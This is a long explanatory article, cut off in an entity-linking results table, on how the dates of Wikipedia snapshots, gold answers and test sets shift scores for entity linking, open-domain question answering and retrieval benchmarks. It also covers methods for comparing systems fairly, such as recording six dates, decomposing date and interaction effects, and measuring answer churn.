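# How dated knowledge sources and test sets shift NLP benchmark scores, and how to compare systems fairly

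## The dates behind a benchmark score

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP systems are usually measured with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of test items with recorded answers, a scoring rule, and often a public table that ranks systems by score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress and began testing them on data their builders had not seen.

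The items in most benchmarks stay the same, but the world they describe changes, and so do the encyclopedias, web pages and training data that systems draw on. The test texts, answers and reference material behind a score usually come from different years. If two systems are scored on the same test using material from different dates, part of the gap between their scores may come from the dates.

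### Three tasks, and what they depend on

Entity linking means matching a name in a text to the entry it refers to in a knowledge base. The knowledge base is a list of entities (people, places, companies and so on) with their descriptions. Researchers very often use Wikipedia and count each article as one entity. Given the sentence "Amazon opened a warehouse near Leipzig", a linker should pick the article on the company, not the one on the river.

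In open-domain question answering, a system receives a question and must find the evidence in a corpus, a large collection of documents. To name the most populous country, for example, it might retrieve a list of countries by population and return the top entry. Language models can also answer such questions without searching a corpus, using what they learned in training. Their answers then depend on the training cutoff, the date after which their training data contain little or nothing.

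Document retrieval stops a step earlier, returning a ranked list of documents as a search engine does. A doctor who searches for COVID-19 treatments, for example, gets back research papers, best first. Researchers test such systems with a test collection. *PageRank without hyperlinks*, a study of search in the biomedical literature, describes a test collection as a set of documents, a set of written information needs called topics, and relevance judgements that record which documents a system should return for each topic. The method goes back to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s.

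All of these tasks rely on gold answers, which are the answers a benchmark records as correct. A gold answer may be the right knowledge-base entry for "Amazon", the name of a country, or the judgement that a certain paper is relevant to a certain topic. Most tests of these tasks also rely on snapshots. A snapshot, or dump, is a copy of a changing resource as it stood on one date, such as the Wikipedia edition of 30 November 2006.

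In *On the Temporality of Priors in Entity Linking*, João (2021) counted where links lead in successive editions of Wikipedia. The word "Amazon" most often linked to the river in the 2006 edition and to Amazon.com in the 2016 edition. A linker that always picks the most frequent target (the one with the highest mention prior) would switch from the river to the company between those editions with no change to its code. Its score would rise or fall depending on whether the test texts mentioned the company or the river.

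In the other case, the gold answer is out of date. SelfAware, a question-answering benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country. As Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), a language model that answers "India" is now right but is marked wrong. Questions like this one, whose correct answer changes over time, are time-sensitive, unlike "Who wrote *Hamlet*?"

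Temporal drift is the general term for a change in measured scores caused by the passing of time while the system stays the same. *Still Fresh?* (2026), a study of retrieval benchmarks, applies the term to the underlying changes in documents, queries and relevance. These changes can be large. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the online repository of LangChain, a software toolkit, shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and the number that supported answers in the benchmark fell from 2,000 to 921.

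### Six dates to write down

A score in any of these tasks depends on up to six dates. The table below is for recording those dates before any comparison, and it includes two published tests as examples. In one, João ran a link-counting method on AIDA/CoNLL, a collection of news stories. In the other, Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on SelfAware.

| Date to record | Link counting on AIDA/CoNLL | GPT-4o-mini on SelfAware |
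|---|---|---|
| Test documents or questions: when people wrote them | 1996 | Partly from question sets published in 2016–2018 |
| Annotation: when people recorded the gold answers, and against what | Against a 2010 knowledge base | No later than the benchmark's release in 2023 |
| Knowledge base or corpus: which snapshot the system used | Wikipedia, 1 July 2016 | None; the model answers from memory |
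| Training cutoff | The same snapshot, since the method learns only from its links | Some time before the model's release in July 2024 |
| Run: when the system produced its answers, and in which version | Immaterial, because a count over a fixed file always comes out the same | Version gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
| Scoring: when, and by what rule | Counts only entities present in all six Wikipedia editions tested | Once against the gold answers, once against facts as of 19 July 2025 |

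A benchmark's release date is a poor stand-in for the date of its answers. SelfAware took questions from older sets, so a given answer in it may be years older than the benchmark. The release date itself can also be unclear. Jiang and colleagues date SelfAware to May 2023 in their text but to July 2023 in their table. Likewise, a model's release date is only the latest possible date for its training cutoff.

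The run date matters most for models that a company hosts. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) warns that companies update such models without notice. He recommends recording version identifiers and access dates and keeping the raw outputs. The same applies to the scoring date when a language model does the scoring.

A timestamp may not be enough to date a model's reply. Anand (2026) studied language models as judges in *Ask Which, Not How Good* and found that 99.8% of the repeat judgements at first came back as byte-identical copies of earlier replies, which the service carrying the requests had stored. A log of times alone would have dated those copies wrongly, but Anand could identify them because the study also logged response identifiers.

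Few published results include such a record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For the median benchmark, 10.7% of the documentation was present. They checked settings such as the prompt template and the sampling temperature (how random the model's output is), so these figures do not measure missing dates. But they do suggest that readers will seldom find a date unless someone made a point of reporting it. They also found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", of which only the second identifies a specific version.

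A shared format would help, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers one with room for a timestamp on each result. The paper's cautionary example is the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The difference came from the evaluation software. The six dates therefore belong alongside the ordinary settings, since dates alone would not explain this 15-point gap.

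### Which changes break the link with old scores

Once the dates are written down, the next step is to establish what changed between them. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) classifies changes in information retrieval (IR) test collections by component (documents, topics or relevance judgements) and by operation (create, update or delete, borrowed from databases). It gives examples for all nine combinations.

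| | Creation | Update | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The collection grows | A web page or online news story gets new content | Documents disappear, for instance over licensing |
| Topics | New subjects of current interest appear | Frequent queries change in popularity | Interest fades, or a topic proves inappropriate |
| Relevance judgements | Old or new assessors add labels | Assessors change their minds or get new guidelines | Labels go because assessors disagreed too much |

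The scheme fits the other tasks fairly well if the documents correspond to the knowledge base, the topics to the questions or names to link, and the judgements to the gold answers. The Amazon case is then an update to the documents. In the China case, a change in the world meant the judgements needed an update, but nobody made it.

Changes to the relevance judgements harm comparison most. Retrieval measures score a system on how well it finds the documents that assessors have marked as relevant (the "recall base"). If labels are added or removed between two dates, a system could return exactly the same list on both and get different scores, which is why Keller and colleagues call scores from such collections "hardly comparable".

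If the topics change between versions, the average covers different questions, and a lower average doesn't show whether the system got worse or the questions got harder. The topics both versions share are still usable, and Keller and colleagues restricted their own tests to those.

Changing only the documents is less of a problem. If the topics and old judgements stay the same, any change in a system's score comes from the documents, and Keller and colleagues treat the old and new scores as comparable. However, new documents have no labels, and many common measures count unlabelled documents as irrelevant, so a system loses points for finding an excellent new paper. A deleted document's label can also remain, leaving a right answer that no system can retrieve. The old and new scores are comparable in that they rely on the same judgements, but those judgements favour systems that retrieve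 older documents. New topics are a bigger problem, because nobody can score systems on them without new judgements.

These changes tend to happen together. TREC-COVID, a test collection of research papers on the pandemic, grew from 51,045 documents to 191,175 over its five rounds, while the number of topics rose from 30 to 50 and assessors made new judgements. A difference between a first-round score and a fifth-round score therefore has several causes, which can't be separated using the two scores alone.

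### Date effects and interactions

Some simple arithmetic shows what running all systems at the same date can repair. Treat a score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall level + system effect + date effect + system-by-date interaction

The overall level is the average over all systems and dates. The system effect is how far one system stands above or below that average across the dates. The date effect is the part of a change that is the same for every system when the date changes, and the interaction is whatever is left: the part that differs from system to system. For system *s* at date *t*, in symbols,

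$$Y_{st} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_t + (\alpha\beta)_{st}$$

This is a standard form in the analysis of experiments. In *Sub-corpora Impact on System Effectiveness*, Ferro and Sanderson (2017) wrote a retrieval score as a grand mean plus effects for the topic, the system and the part of the collection searched, plus an interaction between system and part, plus error. Replacing the part of the collection with the date and leaving out the topic and error terms gives the equation above.

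Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between the last two terms. Suppose the overall level is 70 points, system A stands 2 points above it and system B 2 below, and the test is 5 points easier than average with an old snapshot and 5 points harder with a new one. These values give the first two columns of scores. The last two columns add an interaction. A relies on facts it learned before the old snapshot, while B looks everything up, so A gains 3 points at the old date and loses 3 at the new one, while B loses 3 at the old date and gains 3 at the new one.

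| | Old date, no interaction | New date, no interaction | Old date, with interaction | New date, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 77 | 67 | 80 | 64 |
| System B | 73 | 63 | 70 | 66 |

Without an interaction, A leads by 4 points at either date. Both scores include the overall level and the date effect, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. A pure date effect therefore doesn't distort a comparison at one date, even if every score at that date is low. But if A's score comes from a paper that used the new snapshot and B's from a paper that used the old one, B appears to lead by 6 points, because the 10-point difference between the dates outweighs A's true 4-point lead.

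With the interaction, A leads by 10 points at the old date and trails by 2 at the new one. Both are same-date comparisons, and neither contains a mistake. What survives the subtraction is

$$Y_{At} - Y_{Bt} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \big((\alpha\beta)_{At} - (\alpha\beta)_{Bt}\big)$$

and the order flips when the second bracket is larger than the first and has the opposite sign. Giving both systems the same date cannot prevent this. It only ensures that the answer is about that date.

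Kishore makes the same distinction using generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that splits the variation in scores by source. Effects that interact with the things being measured can change their ranking, so they count as error even for someone who wants only a ranking. Effects that shift every score up or down count as error only when absolute levels matter, as they do in comparisons across studies with different set-ups. In the tutorial's worked example, one model with one prompt has a reliability of .74 out of 1 for ranking and .67 for absolute level. The sizes mean little because the data are simulated, but absolute levels can never be more reliable than rankings, since their error includes all the ranking error plus any error from overall shifts.

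A reference system, a fixed baseline that researchers run at every date, also relies on subtraction. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), the report of an evaluation campaign that tests search systems over time, uses BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, as its reference system. Over the shorter interval, almost half of the systems improved their scores, but only three improved relative to BM25. Most of the apparent gains seem to have come from the test becoming easier.

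Real changes are rarely a pure shift or a pure interaction. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what happened when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate models, so there was also an interaction, which changed the gaps between models but not their ranking.

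Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure the change in score. If every system loses a tenth of its score, a system at 80 loses 8 points and one at 50 loses 5, so there is an interaction when the loss is measured in points but not when it is measured as a proportion. "Date" in the equation can also mean any of the six dates in the record, or several changing at once, so a date effect has a clear cause only if the experimenter changed one date and held the others fixed.

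A table with only one overall score per system and date can't be used to tell an interaction from chance variation between runs. Anand makes the equivalent point about judged benchmarks, where the noise floor can't be estimated from a single run, and so ran everything three times. Gaps in the data are less of an obstacle, because linear mixed-effects models, which are related to the equation above, can handle uneven data. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used them for 30 datasets with very different numbers of queries. These models would also suit a comparison in which some systems were never run at some dates.

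### What a dated score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a tradition in educational testing that treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, so old answers alone do not make a benchmark invalid. Their procedure is to state the inference to be drawn from a score, list the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports. For material that changes over time, the claim has to include a date and a purpose. For example, a score may support the claim that a model reproduces the answers recorded in SelfAware, but not the claim that it knows how things stand today.

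An old test set can therefore be valid for text from its own period. An archive that wants to link the names in newspapers from 1996 has good reason to test on news from 1996, and a linker that assigns every "Amazon" to the company would serve it badly. Using the result to predict performance on this year's news is what Freiesleben and Zezulka call an extrapolation, and it requires separate evidence that the scores, or at least the ranking, carry over. For ImageNet, they find that rankings carry over to other image collections but absolute scores do not, and they limit their claim to rankings. Language tasks may not behave the same way.

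How to treat the interaction also depends on the purpose. Kishore distinguishes conditions that are fixed, because the claim is only about them, from conditions that are a sample of many acceptable ones. In the simulated example, treating the three rating models as fixed raises the reliability of the ranking from .93 to .98, but the higher figure is valid only for a claim about those three models. Similarly, the interaction at a given date is part of the answer if the question is which linker does better with the Wikipedia of July 2016, but it is error if the question is which linker is better in general. A single snapshot cannot show how large that error is.

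## Giving every question-answering system the same text collection

The corpus date is the easiest of the six dates to equalise in open-domain question answering, because every system can search the same files. But published scores on the same questions often come from systems that use different Wikipedia snapshots. How much this harms the comparison depends on how the systems use the text.

### From question to answer

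Most of these systems answer questions in two stages. First, a retriever (or ranker) searches an index of passages, built from the corpus in advance, and returns those most likely to contain the answer. Then a reader, usually a language model, examines those passages. Extractive readers copy a phrase from a passage, while generative readers compose an answer. Using two stages saves time because, as Lu, Lee and Zhao (2021) explain in *SF-QA*, the best readers are far too slow to go through all of Wikipedia for every question.

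Several passages may each offer a candidate answer. SF-QA, the software library that Lu and colleagues built for testing such systems, ranks the candidates by a weighted sum:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{reader}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{rank}}$$

Here $y_{\text{rank}}$ is the retriever's score for the passage, $y_{\text{reader}}$ is the reader's score for the phrase, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A different snapshot can change both scores because it may change which passages rank highest and the words in them.

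The usual measure of success is exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matches a gold answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. R@1 measures the retriever alone, as the percentage of questions for which the top passage contains the answer.

### Three ways a snapshot changes the result

A fact may change between the time annotators mark an answer and the time the text collection is saved. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia, includes the question "what nfl team does robert griffin iii play for". The gold answer is "currently a free agent", but in the late-2018 Wikipedia snapshot that researchers normally use with this dataset, Griffin plays for the Baltimore Ravens. A system that reads the snapshot correctly therefore gets no credit.

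*Atlas* (2022), which introduced a retrieval-based language model of the same name, tested the effect of changing only the text collection. The researchers chose 806 test questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton), and trained the model on the 2017 answers. It matched 57.7% of the 2017 answers when it searched a 2017 Wikipedia, but only 10.2% when it searched a 2020 one. With the 2020 Wikipedia, it instead matched 53.1% of the 2020 answers. T5, a language model that answers from memory and so doesn't use either Wikipedia, scored 12.1% on the 2017 answers. On those answers, Atlas therefore led T5 by 45.6 points with the 2017 Wikipedia and trailed it by 1.9 with the 2020 one. Few ordinary test sets consist entirely of questions whose answers have changed, so this is close to the worst case.

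Wikipedia edits sometimes reword a fact without changing it. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The question is where Kenya ranks on the CPI scale, an index of perceived corruption. The article stated that Kenya "ranks low", so the gold answer is "low". An editor later rewrote the sentence to state that Kenya has "a high degree of corruption". An extractive reader working from the new text might return "high", which conveys the same fact but scores zero.

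A snapshot may also predate the page that holds the answer. Asai and colleagues point out that a 2017 snapshot can hardly contain the answer to a query about a television programme broadcast in 2018. This matters for Natural Questions because Google users typed its queries within a short period, and many are about events of that time, such as the 2018 World Cup.

Changed facts and reworded sentences mostly lower scores on snapshots taken after the annotation, while missing pages lower them on snapshots taken before it. Scores should therefore peak near the annotation date. *Atlas* reports such a peak in another experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on Natural Questions with five Wikipedia snapshots. Exact match was 63.2 with the snapshot from December 2017, 64.0 with December 2018, 62.4 with August 2019, 61.1 with December 2020 and 59.6 with December 2021. Scores fell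 after 2018 even though the researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each snapshot.

### Two retrievers, three snapshots

Some systems can lose more points than others, so these losses can distort comparisons. The clearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested two systems on the open version of SQuAD, in which the system has to find the passage itself. One system retrieved passages with BM25, the keyword-matching method, and the other with Sparta, a neural retriever that learns from examples how to match questions to passages. Both used SpanBERT, an extractive reader. SQuAD's annotators had worked from the 2016 Wikipedia, and Lu and colleagues ran both systems on snapshots from 2016, 2018 and 2020.

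| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | | | |
| BM25 + SpanBERT | 49.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Sparta + SpanBERT | 59.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Sparta's lead | 10.1 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| **F1** | | | |
| BM25 + SpanBERT | 56.7 | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Sparta + SpanBERT | 66.5 | 54.4 | 53.9 |
| **R@1** | | | |
| BM25 | 41.9 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
| Sparta | 50.8 | 39.3 | 42.2 |

Sparta has the higher exact match in all three fair comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the snapshot. The neural retriever adds ten points on the 2016 snapshot, but so little on the 2018 snapshot that a developer who tested only on that one might decide it wasn't worth installing.

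Comparing scores from different Wikipedia snapshots can give the wrong winner. Suppose one paper reports a score of 49.2 for BM25 on the 2016 snapshot, and another reports 46.5 for Sparta on the 2018 snapshot. BM25 appears to lead by 2.7 points, although Sparta beats it on both snapshots when the two systems use the same one. Comparing Sparta on the 2016 snapshot with BM25 on the 2018 snapshot gives Sparta a lead of 13.5 points, which is larger than its lead on any single snapshot.

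Between the 2016 and 2018 snapshots, BM25 lost 3.4 points and Sparta lost 12.8, so a pure date effect in the additive model cannot account for the change. The losses are 7% and 22% of the 2016 scores, so the interaction between date and system appears whether losses are measured in points or percentages. The choice of questions is also unlikely to explain it. SQuAD's development set has 10,570 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about one point. That margin casts doubt on the 0.7-point lead in 2018, but it is too small to explain why the gap shrank by 9.4 points.

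### Why the gap might have moved

Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their figures suggest that most of it arises in retrieval rather than in the reader. Between 2016 and 2018, R@1 fell by 11.5 points for Sparta and by 2.5 for BM25, close to the falls in exact match.

Sparta may have become too closely fitted to the wording of the 2016 Wikipedia, while BM25, which only counts shared words, was less dependent on it. SQuAD would expose this weakness because its crowdworkers wrote their questions after reading the passages. The questions therefore tend to repeat the passages' words, and an edit to a passage breaks the match. But ageing text is probably not the whole explanation, because Sparta's R@1 rose from 39.3 to 42.2 on the 2020 snapshot, while BM25's kept falling.

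The 2018 files may differ from the others in more than their date. SF-QA can split Wikipedia into sentences, paragraphs, chunks of a fixed number of words, or chunks that keep sentences whole. If the 2018 passages happened to suit Sparta badly, the result in the table would look like an effect of the date. Splitting all three snapshots in the same documented way, then reading the questions that only Sparta lost, would help distinguish the two explanations. The interaction also appears without the 2018 snapshot, since Sparta's lead fell by half between 2016 and 2020.

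ColBERT, another learned retriever, lost less accuracy than Sparta. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, tested it on SQuAD with two snapshots and two readers. Exact match was lower on the 2018 snapshot than on the 2016 one, falling 5.8 points with the smaller reader (53.5 to 47.7) and 4.0 points with the larger (58.7 to 54.7). These falls are much closer to BM25's than to Sparta's, so neural retrievers as a class don't seem to be the problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ColBERT's training method collects example passages from the corpus, and a retriever retrained on each snapshot could have adapted to it.

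Khattab and colleagues tested ColBERT on both snapshots because Asai and colleagues had argued that SQuAD calls for a corpus from around the time of its creation. PathRetriever, Asai and colleagues' system, scored 56.5 on the 2016 snapshot. It appears to beat ColBERT by 1.8 points when compared with ColBERT's 54.7 on the 2018 snapshot, but ColBERT wins by 2.2 when both systems use the 2016 snapshot. Other systems, such as the retriever DPR with 36.7, had scores only for 2018, and ColBERT's 2018 score allowed a fair comparison with those too. Researchers who cannot rerun a competitor's system can instead run their own on the competitor's snapshot.

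Even careful researchers mix scores from different snapshots. In their table of SQuAD results, Asai and colleagues place ORQA's score of 20.2 beside scores from the 2016 snapshot, but Khattab and colleagues list the same score under 2018. This doesn't affect the ranking of ORQA and PathRetriever, because the gap between them is 36 points, far larger than any known snapshot effect on SQuAD. But across the four systems with scores on both snapshots, moving from 2016 to 2018 lowered scores by between 3.4 and 12.8 points, so a three-point lead for a 2016 score over a 2018 score is no evidence that one system is better.

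Evidence that the choice of snapshot can greatly change the gap between two systems is still limited. SF-QA compares two systems that share a reader, on one dataset, with one score for each pairing of system and snapshot. It shows that this effect can happen, but not how often it does or whether it occurs with current systems.

### A check that found little effect

A more recent test found a much smaller shift in scores. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) examines whether language models with a search tool notice that a question has no proper answer, for instance because it rests on a false premise. Xie, Sun and colleagues built its 889 multi-step reasoning questions from links in the August 2019 Wikipedia snapshot used in *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a suite of knowledge-based tests, but the models searched a 2018 snapshot.

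To test whether this mismatch mattered, Xie and colleagues reran their best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with the 2019 snapshot. The main measure, the share of questions that a model declines to answer for the right reason, rose from 42.9% to 44.4% (1.6 points before rounding). None of the other four measures in the comparison changed by more than 1.9 points. They ran the model only once with each snapshot, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

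This effect is much smaller than the one in SF-QA, likely for several reasons. One is that the snapshots are closer together. If the 2018 snapshot is the usual December one, only about seven months separate it from KILT's. Over that interval, Atlas's exact match on Natural Questions also changed by 1.6 points, though downwards.

The scoring differs too. A second language model judged whether each reply identified the flaw in the question, so a reworded sentence in Wikipedia would not turn a good reply into a failure, as it can under exact match. The flaws are also fairly durable, since a question that leaves out necessary details will still leave them out after Wikipedia is edited.

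Perhaps most important, the model's average score barely depended on the corpus. It scored 41.4% without search, and searching the 2018 snapshot added only 1.5 points, so a slightly newer snapshot was unlikely to add much more. An extractive reader like SpanBERT, by contrast, can only return words it finds in the passages. Language models can also rely on what they learned in training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found in *Retrieved but Not Read* that models may favour outdated information in their final answers even when the retrieved evidence has influenced their internal predictions. A new snapshot will change such a system's answers less, whether that helps or hurts its score.

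Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch does not drive their main findings. This seems right for the most general finding, that even the best model fails on more than half of the questions. The top model's rank also looks safe, since the runner-up scored 29.5%. But a check on one model shows only how that model's score changed, not whether other models would be affected differently. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 scored 26.8% and 25.2%, also 1.6 points apart, and nobody knows whether they would have ranked in the same order with the 2019 snapshot.

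### Changed answers behind a steady score

A small change in the average can also hide many changes in individual answers. In the HopRefusalBench test, adding search with the 2018 snapshot overturned 20.4% of the model's correct refusals and corrected 16.9% of its other replies, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) introduces the Snapshot Compatibility Audit to measure how individual answers change when the corpus changes.

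The difficulty is that a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions even if nothing has changed. The audit therefore collects two answers per question from each state of the corpus. Call the answers to question $i$ in the old state $L_{i,a}$ and $L_{i,b}$, and those in the new state $H_{i,a}$ and $H_{i,b}$. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The average agreement within a state is

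$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[k(L_{i,a}, L_{i,b}) + k(H_{i,a}, H_{i,b})\big]$$

and the average agreement across the states, over all four possible pairs, is

$$c_i = \frac{k(L_{i,a}, H_{i,a}) + k(L_{i,a}, H_{i,b}) + k(L_{i,b}, H_{i,a}) + k(L_{i,b}, H_{i,b})}{4}$$

The excess churn is the average difference between the two over $N$ questions:

$$\widehat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - c_i)$$

Suppose a system answers "Paris" twice with the old corpus and "Lyon" twice with the new one. Then $w_i$ is 1, $c_i$ is 0, and the question contributes the maximum of 1. If the system instead picks Paris or Lyon at random with equal probability in both states, agreement averages one half both within and across states, so the expected contribution is zero. Measuring agreement within a state requires at least two answers per state.

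Ning and Li applied the audit to 400 questions from Natural Questions, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader. The corpus was FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that an earlier project had divided into seven parts. The retriever could search only the first part in one state and all seven in the other. It returned eight documents per question, and the prompt and settings stayed the same.

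Exact match fell by only 1.50 points, but answers from different states disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of pairs, compared with 10.9% for repeated answers from the same state. The excess churn was 10.25 points (95% interval 7.2 to 13.4). Without the repeats, Ning and Li would have attributed about twice as much change to the corpus as the evidence supports. The problem is worse if $k$ requires identical strings, because 81.2% of pairs from different states then differ, but so do 74.8% of pairs from the same state.

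On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the smaller corpus and a different answer both times with the larger one. Asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it changed from the *Devastator*, which matched the gold answer, to the *Executor*, another of his ships. On a question about the television series *Line of Duty*, it changed from "unknown" to the correct answer. But for 35 of the 40 questions, none of the four answers matched the gold string, so their exact-match scores did not change.

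Two further tests gave similar results. On 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA, excess churn was 2.1 points and exact match rose by 1.25. With a second DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions, churn was 8.75 points and exact match rose by 3. The direction of the average was therefore a poor guide to whether answers had changed.

This experiment enlarged a frozen corpus and did not test the passing of time. The added parts of FineWeb are not a later edition of the first, and Ning and Li state that this "is not a temporal refresh", so the 10.25 points do not estimate the effect of using a newer Wikipedia. Retrieval also lowered the system's exact match on Natural Questions, from 17.6% with no documents to 15.1% with all seven parts, which makes it an odd system to draw lessons from. Still, 78.9% of answer pairs agreed in meaning, even though on average only 1.2 of the eight retrieved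 documents were the same in both states.

The method is easy to apply to dated snapshots. Researchers who rerun a system on a second snapshot can generate two answers per question on each snapshot and report the excess churn next to the scores. For a check like the one in HopRefusalBench, this would separate the snapshot's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

### Which snapshot to choose

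The snapshot nearest the annotation date is usually best for comparing how well systems find and read evidence, because its text is most likely to contain the gold answers. Asai and colleagues did this, using a snapshot from October 2017 for HotpotQA (a set of questions that each require two passages) and one from 20 December 2018 for Natural Questions. For SQuAD, they used the same snapshot as earlier researchers. The match is never perfect, as the Griffin question shows.

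The rule also requires a separate index for every dataset. In a timing test by Lu and colleagues, building the index took 16.2 hours, while the reader took 4.4 hours to answer the SQuAD questions. They therefore published both ready-made indexes and stored retrieval results for several years of Wikipedia.

For KILT, Petroni and colleagues instead moved eleven datasets onto a single snapshot, dated 1 August 2019. For each item, they looked up the original evidence page, following redirects where the title had changed, and searched it for the text most similar to the original evidence. They removed items from the development and test sets if the similarity, measured by BLEU (a score for overlapping words), was below 0.5. This removed 18% of those items on average, excluding the entity-linking datasets. All the tasks can use one index, but the remaining development and test items are those whose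 evidence changed least, so scores on KILT's versions are not comparable with scores on the full datasets.

Many researchers use the 2018 Wikipedia for everything, even in work on the newest systems. Search agents are language models that issue their own queries, often several in a row, before answering. *Search-GRT* (2026) describes a way to train them by reinforcement learning on Wikipedia articles up to 2018. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses the 2018 snapshot for agents that learn when not to answer, copying the set-up of an earlier system, Search-R1. *HALT* (2026), on deciding when an agent should stop searching, also uses a 2018 snapshot. So do the main tests in HopRefusalBench, which cover ten models, including several from 2026.

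Reusing the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot keeps new results comparable with old ones, and the indexes already exist. The snapshot is also from about the right year for Natural Questions. It is less suitable for SQuAD, and results on the snapshot are weak evidence of how an agent would do with today's Wikipedia. Agents trained on the snapshot may also have an advantage over agents trained on other collections, even though all of them search the same files at test time. Nobody seems to have measured this.

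"Wikipedia 2018" doesn't fully identify a corpus either. The version prepared for DPR has 21.0 million passages of 100 words each, while the one in *HALT* has about 7.9 million. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) adds that the DPR version leaves out tables, lists and infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles), so a system can't find answers that appear only in them. A fair comparison requires the same cleaning and passages as well as the same date.

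**The latest snapshot.** A buyer who wants to know which system will work best now should test on recent text. Xiong and Zhang built a fixed corpus for this purpose from the Wikipedia dump of 1 June 2026. It covers about 7.2 million articles, keeps tables where it can, and cuts the text into 10.8 million much longer passages. They did not compare it with an older snapshot, so the effect of the newer date is unknown. They also used it with existing question sets such as HotpotQA, whose questions date from around 2017, so the problems with the Griffin and Kenya questions recur on a larger scale. Anyone using a recent corpus has to check the gold answers first.

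New benchmarks can avoid the mismatch by supplying their own corpus. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) releases about 4.5 million articles from the April 2024 Wikipedia along with its questions, whose answers are lists that change over the years.

If one system's lead shrinks or reverses on a second snapshot of the text collection, the lead depends on the snapshot's date. Each extra snapshot requires another index and another run for every system, but two snapshots, one from the annotation date and one recent, are enough for a first look. If money is short, it makes sense to rerun only the systems with the closest scores, since they are the most likely to change places. With many systems, a rank correlation can summarise how closely the rankings on the two snapshots agree.

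Researchers should decide beforehand whether to retrain the systems for each snapshot, and apply that decision to every system. Retraining, as in the Atlas experiment on Natural Questions, shows what a well-maintained system could achieve, while leaving the systems unchanged shows how a system performs when nobody updates it.

The snapshots should stay in separate indexes. If a retriever can return old and new versions of the same page together, the result may depend on how the system labels them. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave five language models two versions of each of 595 Wikipedia pages and asked about the later date. Moving the label that matched the question's date from the newer version to the older one, without changing the texts or their revision dates, lowered exact match by 37.6 to 51.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, a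 larger change than any in the SF-QA experiment.

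## Matching the knowledge base to the test documents in entity linking

In entity linking, a snapshot supplies the possible answers, not just the text to search as in question answering, because a linker can only choose among the entries of its knowledge base. A newer Wikipedia edition adds, renames and deletes entries. It also changes how often each name links to each entry, which many linkers use as a clue. The test documents and their gold answers do not change.

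### A linker that only counts links

The mention prior turns this clue into a number. For a name $m$ and an entity $e$ in the Wikipedia edition of date $t$, it is

$$P(e^t \mid m) = \frac{\text{number of links in edition } t \text{ that read } m \text{ and lead to } e}{\text{number of links in edition } t \text{ that read } m}$$

In the 2016 edition, for example, 86.15% of the links that read "Obama" lead to Barack Obama, 6.47% to the Japanese city of Obama and 1.79% to a genus of flatworms, so a linker that uses only the prior always picks Barack Obama.

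João ran such a linker on five test sets, with priors from six editions between November 2006 and July 2016. Only the link counts differed between runs, and they excluded names that occurred fewer than 100 times in an edition. João scored only the mentions (occurrences of a name in a text) whose gold entity had a page in all six editions, so the linker was not penalized for pages that did not exist yet. The table gives the percentage of these mentions linked correctly, with the best edition for each test set in bold.

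| Test set | Texts from | Answers from | Mentions | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2004 | 2000 | 2010 | 257 | 77.19 | 81.17 | **82.63** | 80.96 | 80.54 | 79.49 |
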